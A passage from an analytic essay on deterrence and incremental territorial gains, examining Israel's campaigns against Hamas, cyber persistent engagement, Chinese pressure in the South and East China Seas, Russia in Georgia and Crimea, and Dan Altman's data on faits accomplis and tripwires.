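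Statistical studies of the uprising offer little evidence that retaliation reduced attacks. *The Cycle of Violence?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2008) used daily counts of deaths from September 2000 to January 2005 to test whether killings by one side helped to predict later killings by the other. Israeli forces responded predictably to Palestinian attacks, but Israeli violence predicted neither a rise nor a fall in later killings by Palestinians. *Both Sides Retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* (Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher, 2010) included rocket fire that killed nobody, and found that killings by Israel led to more of it.

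*Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth 2012) compared Israeli repression with conciliatory actions between 1987 and 2004. Attacks tended to stay level or increase after repression, and generally decreased after conciliation. These studies cannot fully separate the effect of an action from the circumstances in which a government chose it. They are also better at detecting effects over days or months than at detecting a belief that takes years to form, so they are stronger evidence against quick deterrence than against Ben-Gurion's slower version.

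### Four campaigns against Hamas

When Hamas took control of Gaza in 2007, some Israeli officials expected it to become easier to deter, because it now had buildings that Israel could hit and a population that would hold it responsible for living conditions. Israel fought large campaigns against it in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. The political scientist Amir Lupovici writes in *Israeli Deterrence and the October 7 Attack* (INSS, 2024) that Israeli planners saw each round as part of a cumulative process. After each one, they announced that they had achieved or restored deterrence.

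The intervals between these campaigns did not grow steadily longer. The second campaign came nearly four years after the first, the third just over a year and a half later, and the fourth almost seven years after that. Hamas then attacked in October 2023, less than two and a half years after the fourth. Israel also fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in 2019 and 2022.

The rounds also became more severe, the opposite of what Bar had predicted. Hamas's rockets reached Yavne and Beersheba in the first campaign, Tel Aviv and Jerusalem in the second, and Haifa in the third. The longer ranges partly reflect better rockets, but Hamas still chose to fire them at larger cities. Lupovici also finds that the violence increased from one round to the next.

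For a while, the third campaign looked like an exception. In 2017, Kirchofer noted that the border had been quieter since 2014 than at any time since Hamas took over Gaza. None of the occasional rockets came from Hamas, which was arresting members of other groups who fired them. Because Hamas had apparently rebuilt its arsenal quickly and its political position had not changed much, he thought deterrence was the most likely explanation, "at least for the time being".

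On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the Gaza barrier, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The attack was far larger than the rocket fire the campaigns had aimed to prevent.

Lieberman believes Hamas expected Israel to respond with another limited campaign followed by a ceasefire. If so, Hamas had learned from the earlier rounds that Israel would retaliate and roughly where it would stop. A senior Hamas official, Mousa Abu Marzouk, later said the attack would not have happened if the group had known the consequences. But Spiegel and Inbar think Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, evidently knew the attack would bring unprecedented destruction and thought it was worth it. Abu Marzouk spoke after the war had ruined Gaza, when he had reason to distance himself from the decision, so his remark is not conclusive evidence of what Sinwar believed beforehand.

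### The attrition trap

Lieberman describes Israel's position before the attack as an attrition trap. In such a trap, a weaker side that cannot win a decisive battle tries to outlast its opponent. Hamas hid its fighters in tunnels and among civilians, then fired rockets. Israel could destroy buildings and kill commanders from the air, but Hamas survived and started again. Sending troops into the cities would have led to many Israeli deaths, and Palestinian civilian deaths brought foreign pressure to stop. Hamas could therefore doubt Israel's threat of a full invasion. Each round ended with a ceasefire, which Hamas could present as proof of its endurance.

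Iron Dome made it easier for Israel to tolerate each round of attacks, because it intercepted about 90 per cent of the rockets it engaged. To illustrate with Maass's model, suppose a ground campaign would bring a loss of 5 but would certainly prevent a present loss of 4 and later losses of 3. Israel would act, because the campaign would prevent more loss than it caused. If Iron Dome reduces the present loss to 0.4, the campaign prevents losses of only 3.4, so Israel stays out. That choice is sensible if the later losses really are 3, but disastrous if Hamas is using the time to prepare a much larger attack.

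Lieberman's solution is a limited ground campaign that defeats the enemy's whole strategy, followed by withdrawal before an occupation starts a new war of attrition. He cites the Sinai war of 1956, Israel's offensive in the West Bank in 2002 and the Lebanon war of 2006. But Israeli troops also entered Gaza in 2009 and 2014 without securing a lasting peace. Lieberman says that in 2009 the troops could find few valuable targets without entering built-up areas, and withdrew to avoid losses.

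His theory is hard to test because it requires both a sufficiently large victory and a sufficiently early withdrawal. If a campaign does not bring quiet, he can say that Israel did too little or stayed too long. In 2025 he predicted that deterrence would take hold after the Gaza war "if properly maintained", so he could similarly attribute a failure to poor maintenance.

Spiegel and Inbar draw nearly the opposite lesson. Writing for Molad, an Israeli institute that campaigns for a political settlement with the Palestinians, they argue that deterrence can only preserve a situation that both sides find tolerable. If one side finds it intolerable, even heavy punishment may not stop it from looking for a way to attack. They recommend diplomacy to change the situation, together with denial, which on the Gaza border would have meant stationing enough troops to repel an assault. Denial also requires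 less guesswork, since Israel can judge its own defences more easily than it can judge how much Hamas values a war.

Kirchofer's account of the 1990s offers some support for diplomacy. While the Oslo peace process offered Palestinians the prospect of a state, the Palestinian Authority imprisoned Hamas's fighters, and by 1999 violence had fallen to its lowest level since the accords. Palestinian leaders told a former Israeli security chief that they did this to get a state and would stop if they no longer expected one. The talks failed, the Authority released the prisoners, and the uprising followed. This suggests that the prospect of a political settlement can restrain violence while people believe in it, but it does not show that Hamas itself would have accepted one.

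The events of 2023 also raise doubts about denial, because Israel had an expensive barrier. It blocked tunnels, but Hamas crossed above ground after using drones to cut off soldiers' view of the border. Many of the troops who might have stopped them were in the West Bank. Spiegel and Inbar can fairly say that a barrier without enough soldiers is weak denial. But a state can more easily work out after an attack how many soldiers it needed than keep that many in place through years of apparent calm.

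### The defenders' reply

Supporters of cumulative deterrence accept that some attacks will still happen. Lupovici notes that researchers often see a partial success when terrorists delay an attack, scale it down or switch targets. Kirchofer thought it remarkable that most Israelis could lead normal lives beside a group that wanted to destroy their state. But he warned in 2017 that violence was likely to return if its causes remained, and that Israel had to make keeping the peace more rewarding for Hamas than breaking it. On this view, Israel used half of the method, because it punished Hamas repeatedly but did not make peace attractive enough.

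The reply is partly reasonable, since police forces do not eliminate crime either, but a measure of partial success has to count rare disasters as well as ordinary years. A policy that halves rocket fire has not succeeded if it also gives the opponent time to prepare an attack that does more harm than all the rockets did. Lupovici concludes that Israeli deterrence failed even by the partial standard, because it neither delayed the October 2023 attack nor reduced its scope.

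### Why quiet is weak evidence

An opponent who is afraid to attack and an opponent who is preparing to attack may both stay quiet. Suppose a group is equally likely to be deterred or secretly preparing, and that the chance of a year without an attack is 90 per cent if it is deterred and 80 per cent if it is preparing. After five quiet years, the probability that the group is deterred rises only from 50 to 64 per cent. If a preparing group can control its fighters as well as a deterred one, the quiet gives no information about which kind of group it is.

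Spiegel and Inbar list other ordinary reasons for quiet, including internal disputes, reorganisation and fighting elsewhere. They also cite the journalist Ronen Bergman, who reported, based on documents found in Gaza, that Hamas deliberately encouraged Israel to believe it wanted calm and economic growth. If an opponent knows that a defender treats quiet as proof of deterrence, it can stay quiet to make the defender less vigilant.

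Israeli leaders also had reasons to want to believe that Hamas was deterred. In 2023, when Hamas stayed out of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu attributed its restraint to the losses it had suffered in 2021. Lupovici argues that Israel had come to see itself as a country that deters its enemies, so admitting that deterrence had failed would have threatened its self-image as well as its policy. Believing that Hamas was deterred also allowed the government to pursue agreements with other Arab states without addressing the Palestinian question.

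Some kinds of evidence are better than quiet for judging whether an opponent was deterred. It helps to know whether the opponent passed up a good opportunity to attack, what its leaders told each other in private, and whether it was training and arming for an attack. The evidence that Nasser was deterred is stronger than the evidence for Hamas after 2014, because he had strong political reasons to fight and was recorded telling other Arab leaders that they lacked the military means. Intelligence on preparations can also be misread, but it can reveal an attack being prepared during a quiet period.

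### Learning from one country

Israel's repeated punishment of Hamas did not build up restraint, which is enough to disprove the claim that repeated punishment reliably does so. A long case also lets historians trace in detail how punishment might produce restraint, for example by checking whether leaders cited earlier retaliation when they decided against an attack.

We cannot infer from Israel's campaigns against Hamas how often repeated punishment works. The campaigns were not separate trials, since each side learned from the last one and Hamas changed its leaders and weapons in between. Israel also tended to launch large operations when violence was unusually high, so some decline was likely afterwards even if the operations had no effect. Rocket fire fell dramatically after the 2008–09 campaign, but we don't know how much of the fall was due to deterrence, and we cannot observe what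 Hamas would have done if Israel had never retaliated. Israel is also an unusual defender, with hostile groups on its borders and a public accustomed to military action, so other governments may be unable to sustain the same policy.

### Continuous contest in cyberspace

Hackers steal data or gain access to networks in many small intrusions, which makes cyberspace a natural place to try cumulative deterrence. Turunen and Kari set out five requirements for doing so, which the scholar Uri Tor adapted from the Israeli model. The defender must communicate its red lines, attach consequences to attacks, and show that it can respond with military, diplomatic or financial tools as well as with hacking. It must also have overwhelming superiority in cyberspace and keep improving its own defences.

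Turunen and Kari doubt that any state can achieve such superiority in such a complex domain. To retaliate, the defender must identify the attacker, which takes time, and have a weapon suited to the target. A cyber weapon may work only once, because using it reveals the flaw it exploits. Israel has sometimes avoided these problems by using conventional force, as when it bombed a Hamas cyber centre in 2019. Even so, Turunen and Kari think that Israel's adversaries have continued to test its defences, and that cyber deterrence contributes to Israel's overall deterrence but does not work on its own.

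The American scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett proposed a different approach in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). They argued that opponents in cyberspace are in constant contact, because their networks are always connected and new flaws keep appearing. A government that waits for an intrusion large enough to punish will lose many smaller contests that together matter a great deal. It should search for intruders continuously, expose their tools and disrupt the systems they work from. US Cyber Command adopted this doctrine, called persistent engagement, in 2018. Around the congressional elections that November, it reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political disinformation.

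Persistent engagement depends less on fear than cumulative deterrence does. Its supporters hope that opponents will eventually learn restraint, but even if it fails as punishment and they learn nothing, it can still work as denial by disrupting their intrusions.

The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon is a difficult test for Cyber Command's policy of persistent engagement. It entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future crisis. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years, almost the whole period since Cyber Command adopted the policy. The FBI had recently removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers, but security researchers later reported that the group was rebuilding its router network.

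The other group, Salt Typhoon, spied on telecommunications companies. The White House said in December 2024 that the group had breached at least nine American firms, and by August 2025 the FBI was reporting victims in about 80 countries. US intelligence agencies concluded in their annual threat assessment of March 2025 that the two campaigns showed China's growing ability to compromise American infrastructure.

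These intrusions are strong evidence against the idea that the United States had deterred China from small gains in cyberspace. Punishing them was difficult, partly because Salt Typhoon's espionage resembled what American agencies do abroad. The intrusions are weaker evidence against persistent engagement, because Cyber Command works mainly outside the United States, while the intruders were inside private companies' networks in the United States. China might also have gained more if the United States had not contested it, though supporters of persistent engagement could say that after almost any breach.

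A more useful measure is how long intruders keep their access and how much effort they need to regain it. By this measure, removing malware from the routers was a modest success, since the group had to rebuild. Five years of undetected access was a serious failure, which neither retaliation nor continuous contest could correct until somebody found the intruders.

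## Case comparisons from the China Seas and Ukraine

Defenders have rarely punished China for small gains around the disputed reefs and islands of the South and East China Seas. They have instead sent ships, lodged protests, invoked treaties and published video. Western governments responded to Russia's gains in Ukraine mainly with economic sanctions. The table compares seven episodes by what the challenger gained or sought, how others responded, and who held the place a decade or more later.

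| Episode | Gained or sought | First answer | Main tools | A decade or more later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Control of the lagoon | Within two days | A warship, then talks | China in control |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2016 | A feared artificial island | Before any dredging | US warning and military display | No island, but record Chinese patrols |
| Spratly reefs, from 2013 | Military bases on seven reefs | After dredging began | Statements and naval passages | Bases in use |
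| Senkaku Islands, from 2012 | Regular presence in nearby waters | At once | Japanese coast guard, US treaty | Japan in control, frequent Chinese patrols |
| Second Thomas Shoal, 2013–14 | Isolation of a Philippine outpost | Within days of the first blocked delivery | Resupply, journalists, US aircraft | Outpost still there |
| Georgia, 2008 | Two breakaway regions | During the fighting | Georgian army, then diplomacy | Russia in control |
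| Crimea, 2014 | The whole peninsula | After the seizure | Sanctions | Russia in control |

### Nine incidents at sea

In *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia* (2017), Green, Hicks and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compared nine incidents that began between 2009 and 2014. They chose cases that differed in period, subject, participants and outcome, and wrote a detailed history of each. They sorted the cases by whether China wanted control of a place or a change in the rules, and by whether China was contesting something or exploiting what it already had.

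The United States did best when China contested rules. In 2009, Chinese vessels harassed the Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. The ship withdrew but returned within days with a destroyer, and China then ended the standoff. The United States did worst when China built on places it already controlled. Results were mixed in the other two groups of cases. In 2013, for example, China ordered aircraft to identify themselves in a zone over the East China Sea. Some countries told their aircraft to comply, but China had not acted on its threats against aircraft that ignored the order.

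Green and colleagues advise governments to make only threats they will carry out, to say clearly what they oppose, and to accept some risk of escalation. They also recommend planning more closely with allies and reassuring China that the United States does not object to its rise. They find that safety agreements made American behaviour easier to predict while leaving China free to take risks with its coast guard. The American and Chinese militaries agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft, but China refused similar rules for coast guards, where it has the advantage.

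These lessons come from the same nine cases that illustrate them, so those cases cannot test them. Nearly ten years of later events provide a better check.

### Scarborough Shoal

Scarborough Shoal is a coral atoll about 140 miles from Manila, and the Philippines controlled it in practice until 2012. That April, a Philippine aircraft spotted Chinese fishing boats there, and the Philippines sent its largest warship to stop them. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a CSIS project that monitors these disputes, has reconstructed what followed. Two unarmed Chinese patrol ships arrived before the Filipinos could make arrests. The Philippines soon replaced its warship with a coast guard vessel, but talks broke down over the fishermen's catch and over who should leave first. China later pulled back two ships, but the Philippines, perhaps out of confusion, sent in another of its own. By 21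 May, two Philippine vessels faced five Chinese government ships and more than a dozen trawlers.

The Philippines withdrew from Scarborough Shoal on 15 June. In the usual account, an American diplomat had negotiated a mutual withdrawal and China broke the agreement. In the other, the Chinese negotiator had promised only to pass the suggestion to her superiors, but Manila heard that China had agreed. Either way, by July Chinese ships were reportedly chasing Filipino fishermen from the shoal. The National Interest's *Learning the Lessons of Scarborough Reef* reports that Chinese officials and commentators began to speak of a "Scarborough Model" for taking disputed territory.

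Four years later, American officials feared China would build an island there. The head of the US Navy said in March 2016 that Chinese ships might be surveying the shoal, though Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative images from 24 March showed no dredging. That month, President Obama warned China's leader, Xi Jinping, of serious consequences if China reclaimed land at Scarborough. China then withdrew its ships from the area, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Mother Jones (2016). American military aircraft flew near the shoal in April, and China built nothing there.

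This may be the best example of a warning that worked, but the evidence is thin. *Successful Signaling at Scarborough Shoal?* (Cooper and Douglas 2016) offered deterrence as a hypothesis. Cooper and Douglas also worked on the CSIS study, which cites their article for its claim that the American effort "may have paid dividends", so the study does not independently confirm the hypothesis. CSIS's *What Works*, a summary of a 2018 conference, reports a firmer verdict from Kelly Magsamen, but she had worked on Asia policy in Obama's Pentagon and was judging her own side's work. A former official told the Financial Times that the Chinese military seemed to favour action, but that Xi had not necessarily decided anything. China also soon had other reasons to wait, as a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, took office that summer and sought better relations with Beijing.

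China still had not built an island at the shoal by mid-2026, but it had greatly increased its presence there. Sato (2026), in *Occupational Risk?*, counted 516 ship-days of coast guard patrols (one ship present for one day) in 2024, or about 1.4 ships a day. The count rose to 1,099 in 2025, about 3 ships a day, and reached 933 in the first half of 2026, about 5 a day. China also declared a nature reserve at the shoal and installed buoys. In May 2026, a floating platform six metres square appeared in the lagoon. China called it a temporary research facility and removed it on 17 June, after a Philippine protest. Sato points out that China did all this without reclaiming land or building a permanent structure, the two acts that would cross the traditional red lines.

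The increase also shows how easily a baseline can move. In January 2026, a Philippine navy spokesman reported three Chinese coast guard ships at Scarborough and 41 Chinese vessels across four disputed places. He called these "still within the normal numbers that we track", according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines* (2026), a news report. Three coast guard ships was about the daily average for 2025 but twice the average for 2024. Officials who redefine normal every year may never see a steady increase as abnormal.

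### Island building in the Spratlys

In late 2013, China began piling dredged sand onto seven reefs it already occupied in the Spratly Islands. It eventually created about 3,200 acres of land and built three airfields. Throughout 2015, Obama and other American leaders called on China to stop, but they did not obstruct the dredgers or threaten a penalty. Green and colleagues think these warnings did harm because they led allies to expect a response that never came. To stop the work, the United States might have had to disable dredging equipment by force, and it would not take that risk for reefs China already held.

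American warships sailed near the reefs to dispute China's claims over the surrounding waters, but this had little effect on construction ashore. Xi said in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands. By 2017, China had built shelters for fighter jets and installed advanced radar and short-range defences there.

Manila protested strongly about a small floating platform because it had already seen China expand its structures on Mischief Reef. China described the first ones, in 1995, as shelters for fishermen. The reef now has a runway, hangars, radar and missiles, as the Philippine coast guard's spokesman, Jay Tarriela, recalled in The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026).

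Vietnam had more success in 2014, when China placed an oil rig in waters that both countries claim. Vietnam sent dozens of coast guard and other government vessels to disrupt it, and kept them there for weeks despite a much larger Chinese force. China removed the rig ahead of schedule. Green and colleagues conclude that a defender who accepts enough risk can reverse a fait accompli. But a typhoon was approaching, China said the rig had finished its work, and a rig is much easier to remove than an island.

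### The Senkaku Islands and Second Thomas Shoal

Japan administers the uninhabited Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea, which China and Taiwan also claim. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Counter-Coercion Series* recounts that the governor of Tokyo tried to buy three of them from their private owner. Japan's national government bought them instead in September 2012, and China responded with regular patrols by government ships. Japan met the patrols with its own coast guard. In April 2014, Obama said publicly that the American defence treaty with Japan covered the islands, and Green and colleagues report that tensions then appeared to stabilise.

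But China kept up the patrols. Japan's coast guard observed Chinese government vessels near the islands on 355 days of 2024, a record at the time. Mullins's more recent assessment, *Deterring Gray-Zone Warfare*, notes that trying to match these patrols shows resolve but strains resources. As of late 2026, Japan still administers the islands, but China has a routine presence around them that it lacked before 2012.

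The Philippines holds Second Thomas Shoal, in the Spratlys, with a rusting warship called the Sierra Madre. It ran the ship aground there in 1999 and stationed marines aboard, which was itself a fait accompli. According to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, China complains that the Philippine president blamed a malfunction and promised to tow the ship away. The Philippines publicly admitted in 2014 that it had grounded the ship deliberately.

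That March, the Chinese coast guard turned back supply boats for the first time. The Philippines dropped food by air and then sent another boat with fresh marines and journalists, while American aircraft flew overhead. A Chinese cutter ordered the boat to stop, but the boat escaped into water too shallow for the cutter. China said the earlier boats had carried construction materials, and the Philippines later did renovate the wreck. Beijing saw these repairs as small steps towards a permanent base, so each government could accuse the other of salami tactics.

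Later supply runs were much more dangerous. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine boats and collided with them. On 17 June 2024, Chinese coast guard personnel carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The two governments reached a provisional arrangement for deliveries the next month, and the runs over the following year saw no comparable clash. BusinessWorld reported in January 2026 that fourteen Chinese coast guard and militia vessels were at the shoal. Mullins credits the continuing deliveries with preventing China from cementing its control.

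### Publishing the incidents

In early 2023, the Philippine coast guard began routinely publishing video and photographs of its encounters with Chinese ships. The journalists aboard the supply boat in 2014 had served a similar purpose. According to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, their presence appeared to help by putting Beijing's reputation at stake, but embarrassing China could easily have backfired. The American aircraft and the shallow water may have mattered as much as the journalists.

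The most violent clashes at Second Thomas Shoal came after the new publicity policy began, though China might have gone further without it. Publicity probably works best against an opponent who depends on denial. Diaz argues in *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* that publicly naming an attacker gives the attacker more to lose from another attack. His guide covers deniable acts such as cable cutting, and excludes the Chinese coast guard because its ships operate openly. Even exposing a lie may not reverse an opponent's gains. In 2014, private investigators used social media to identify Russian soldiers in Ukraine whom Moscow had denied sending, but Russia did not withdraw.

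China publicises its patrols too, and the Philippines sometimes denies that they happened. In late November 2026, China's military announced combat-readiness patrols around Scarborough Shoal. The Philippine military replied that it had seen Chinese vessels but no such patrol, and accused Beijing of trying to create "an illusion of presence", according to the Daily Tribune's *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026). Constant monitoring lets the Philippines challenge exaggerated claims as well as record real incidents.

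Publicizing incidents has helped win foreign support, but it has not stopped China by itself. Mullins thinks documenting incidents helps establish legitimacy and prepare for a coordinated response. Publicity also gives both sides the shared count that Wolitzky's model requires, but the Philippines has not announced how many ships at Scarborough Shoal would trigger a response.

### Georgia and Crimea

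Russia took far more territory in Georgia and Ukraine than China took at any reef. Maass still treats Russia's gains as salami tactics, because each was limited enough to avoid a war with the United States. He compares them with the American annexation of Florida two hundred years earlier and finds that similar conditions encouraged both countries to expand.

Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s with Russian help. In August 2008, after days of clashes, Georgian forces attacked the South Ossetian capital. Russia defeated them within five days and then recognised both regions as independent. Western governments condemned Russia's actions but imposed no major economic sanctions, and the following year the new Obama administration sought a "reset" in relations with Moscow.

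Russia's seizure of Crimea drew a stronger reaction. Russian soldiers without insignia seized the peninsula's parliament in late February 2014, and Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Most of the surrounded Ukrainian garrisons did not fight. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, then tightened them in July as war spread in eastern Ukraine. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that these sanctions and Russia's countermeasures had initially reduced Russian output by 1 to 1.5 per cent. Russia still held Crimea in 2024.

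The sanctions punished Russia without reversing its gain, and in Maass's model a determined challenger should go ahead in that situation. Supporters argued that the sanctions discouraged Russia from going further in 2014. But Ukrainian troops also fought in the east that summer and recaptured several towns, so the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of armed resistance. Any restraint the sanctions produced ended in February 2022, when Russia abandoned small steps and launched a full-scale invasion.

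### Early answers

Panellists at the 2018 CSIS conference recommended early, bold action, and the two American responses to island building seem to support that advice. The United States warned China over Scarborough in 2016, before any dredging, and China built no island there. The American protests over the Spratlys came after work had begun, and they failed to stop it.

A fast response can make things worse if it gives a stronger challenger an excuse to escalate. The Philippines responded within two days in 2012 but still lost Scarborough Shoal, and its use of a warship against fishing boats helped China present itself as the injured party. Wong (2024), in *The 2012 Scarborough Shoal Standoff*, concludes that the Philippines instigated the crisis and China escalated it. Green and colleagues find that China has typically contested control of a place after an American ally appeared to overreach.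 Georgia's attack in 2008 similarly gave Russia a justification for invading.

An early response has a clearer advantage when the challenger has not yet taken anything, because the challenger can stop without giving anything back. The response may also reach the challenger's government before it has decided what to do. The Japan Forum on International Relations dates the Chinese leadership's decision to use coercion at Scarborough to early May 2012, after China's foreign ministry had argued for negotiation. On 30 April, American officials had met their Philippine counterparts and declined to say whether the two countries' defence treaty covered the South China Sea. A clear statement that day would have reached Beijing before the leadership decided, though we don't know whether it would have changed the decision.

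Governments can respond quickly only if they have agreed beforehand what to do. Diaz cites a Chinese-flagged ship that was implicated in damage to a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia in 2023 and reached Russian waters before anyone stopped it. He attributes its escape to the lack of an agreed response, since the authorities had enough ships.

### Physical presence

Protest alone did not recover any of the places in the table. Japan and the Philippines kept the places where they maintained patrols or a garrison. This is some evidence that physical presence helps, but the Philippines also had ships at Scarborough for two months in 2012 before withdrawing them.

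The Sierra Madre is different because it cannot leave. To take Second Thomas Shoal, China would have to remove the marines by force or starve them out. This leaves the decision to escalate to China, as Maass recommends. American ships near Scarborough do not create the same obstacle. Chinese vessels shadowed them during drills with the Philippines in June 2026 (Zhang 2026, *PLA vessels shadow US-Philippine drills in South China Sea near disputed shoal*), but the drills did not prevent China from controlling the lagoon.

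A garrison also needs food and repairs. At Second Thomas Shoal, China put pressure on the supply boats, which it could block or board without attacking the outpost. The Philippines has held the shoal by repeatedly getting supplies through despite this pressure. Defenders may also station people in the places they are most determined to keep, so that determination may explain some of the apparent success of stationing people there.

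### Treaty commitments

The United States later gave the Philippines the clarity it had withheld in 2012. In March 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that an armed attack on Philippine forces, aircraft or public vessels in the South China Sea would activate the treaty. Guidelines agreed in 2023 specified that this included attacks on the coast guard.

Chinese pressure at Second Thomas Shoal became harsher after 2019. It should have become milder if an explicit commitment moved the contest to a lower level. The Chinese coast guard used sirens and megaphones there in 2014, and water cannon and boarding parties ten years later. Philippine officials said the June 2024 clash was not an armed attack, so it did not activate the treaty. In the Senkakus, China was already using patrols instead of armed force before Obama's statement in 2014.

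The treaty commitments may have kept these contests from becoming wars, but they did not end them or reliably make them milder. They also did not cover many gains made without an armed attack. The United States promised to respond to an armed attack on Philippine vessels but took no position on who owns Scarborough Shoal. China can fill the waters around the shoal with ships without attacking anyone.

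### Small gains as a sign that deterrence works

The political scientists J Andrés Gannon, Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Peter Schram read such contests more favourably in *The Shadow of Deterrence*. They argue that a capable challenger may use mild methods because it fears the response to harsher ones, so gray-zone activity can show that deterrence of war is working.

The argument does not apply to every small gain. A challenger may choose mild methods simply because they are sufficient and take fewer resources. If fear of retaliation is holding it back, it should use more force where retaliation is less likely. If it only wants to save resources, a weaker threat of retaliation should make little difference. Gannon and his co-authors examined Russian interventions since the 1990s and found that Russia used less force where Western deterrence was stronger. Russia invaded Georgia and Ukraine,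 which were outside NATO, but has used cyberattacks and airspace violations against the Baltic states, which are members.

China's record loosely fits the same pattern. China fought deadly clashes with Vietnam in 1974 and 1988 and with India in 2020, and neither country had an American defence treaty. Its pressure on Japan and the Philippines, which do have such treaties, has been far less deadly. But these cases are few and differ in other ways, since the clash with India happened on a mountain border and those with Vietnam took place in an earlier period.

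Salami tactics can still do harm under this reading, because a defender can deter war and still lose territory. Mullins judges the policies by whether China stopped its coercion, and concludes that no operational response has ultimately deterred it. He draws on research by Lyle Morris and colleagues, who think the most aggressive acts may be easier to deter, but that governments will have to manage persistent low-level ones. Both readings can be correct, because a policy can prevent an invasion without preventing another patrol.

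### Attempts that left no trace

Green and colleagues chose their cases from incidents that happened. If a government considers a move and abandons it out of fear, there is usually no incident to study. Comparing only visible attempts can therefore make a strong deterrent look useless.

Suppose a challenger considers taking 100 places from a defender with strong commitments and 100 from a defender with weak ones. The strong commitments dissuade it from trying to take 80, and it succeeds in 15 of the other 20. The weak commitments dissuade it from only 20, and it succeeds in 60 of the other 80. An analyst who sees only the attempts finds a 75 per cent success rate against both defenders, even though the first lost 15 places and the second lost 60.

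The opposite mistake is to credit deterrence whenever a territory is left alone, even if no challenger wanted it. Historical counts of territorial seizures avoid relying on a few famous incidents, but they also miss seizures that were planned and never carried out. The cases here are also not independent, because they involve only two challengers and China appears to have learned from Scarborough Shoal in 2012.

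The reported warning of 2016 is a rare case in which a deterred attempt may have left evidence. We know about it largely because American officials discussed it, and they had an interest in claiming success. Chinese records could show whether Xi had been about to approve construction or whether no such plan existed.

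## Whether advance commitments bind

The political scientist Dan Altman compiled data on territorial seizures since 1918 and used them to study which places states seize and how.

### Seizures since 1918

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) sorts territorial gains by method. An attempt to conquer a whole state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, counts as brute force. Land that a state hands over under threat, such as the Sudetenland in 1938, counts as coercion. An attempt to take a small part of a state, such as Crimea, counts as a fait accompli.

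*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) reports that states have gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by coercion. A challenger that takes a strip of land does not need a believable threat to get it, though a threat may help to keep it. Any warning from the defender therefore has to deter the challenger before it takes the land.

The coding infers the challenger's intentions from the size of the target, which may be wrong in some cases. It also counts the territory that threats obtained but not the threats that failed. We can therefore conclude that faits accomplis produce more gains than threats, but not that a typical fait accompli is more likely to succeed.

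By 2018, Altman had counted 36 attempts to seize islands. Only one led to war, when Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In the century before 2018, no third country fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure. This record is discouraging for a small state that relies on an ally, though the count leaves out any seizures that an ally's promise deterred.

### Lines with gaps

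Two-thirds of the seizures in Altman's thesis targeted a gray area, by which he means either an island lying awkwardly between two countries' main territories or a stretch of border whose position is ambiguous. He argues that challengers choose these places because seizing them carries less risk of war.

To judge the two-thirds figure, we need to know how common gray areas are. Suppose challengers could seize any of 300 places, 60 of which are gray areas, and 20 of their 30 seizures happen in gray areas. They then seize one in three gray areas but only one in 24 of the other places. If 200 of the 300 places were gray areas, the same 30 seizures would amount to one in ten places of each kind, which shows no preference. Challengers may also want gray areas more because they are more likely to have a claim to them.

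A red line can fail because it is imprecise, like the rule against going "in the water" in Schelling's example. It can also be precise but incomplete. A court order that forbids a farmer to move his fence does not stop him from planting a hedge on his neighbour's side. Limits on nuclear programmes and AI developers' promises to pause can be incomplete in the same way.

The Berlin Blockade, one of Altman's two case studies, shows how both sides can use such gaps. In June 1948, the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into the western part of the city without attacking anyone. The Western powers could have sent an armed convoy but flew in supplies instead. The Soviets would have had to shoot down aircraft to stop the flights, which they were unwilling to do. They lifted the blockade the following May.

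Altman's other case is the Cuban Missile Crisis. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba, but Soviet leaders had already decided to send them and were hiding the shipments. Even an exact line does little to deter a challenger that has already decided to cross it and expects to do so undetected. Altman concludes that states in a crisis often look for ways to advance without attacking, rather than only testing each other's willingness to fight.

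### The case for tripwires

Stationing soldiers can deter some encroachments that verbal commitments don't cover. Schelling thought the garrison in West Berlin worked partly because the city was too small for the Western powers to ignore minor encroachments. A challenger who has to kill soldiers to advance cannot pretend that nothing has changed. In terms of Maass's model, the soldiers' deaths add a penalty k for a defender who does nothing.

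Altman thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, and cites West Berlin as a precedent. He considers the absence of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands a serious vulnerability. But he warns that sending troops can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli itself. Allied soldiers may not be enough to deter an attack, and the risk of sending American soldiers may not be justified. He suggests that if China seized only the largest island, Japan could occupy the smaller ones, a response stronger than a protest but short of a counterattack.

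A challenger can also try to remove the soldiers without killing them. In 1982, Argentine forces overran the small garrison of Royal Marines in the Falklands without killing any. Britain went to war anyway, but not because any of the garrison had died. Russia likewise took most of Ukraine's bases in Crimea without a fight.

### Berlin, Korea and Belgium

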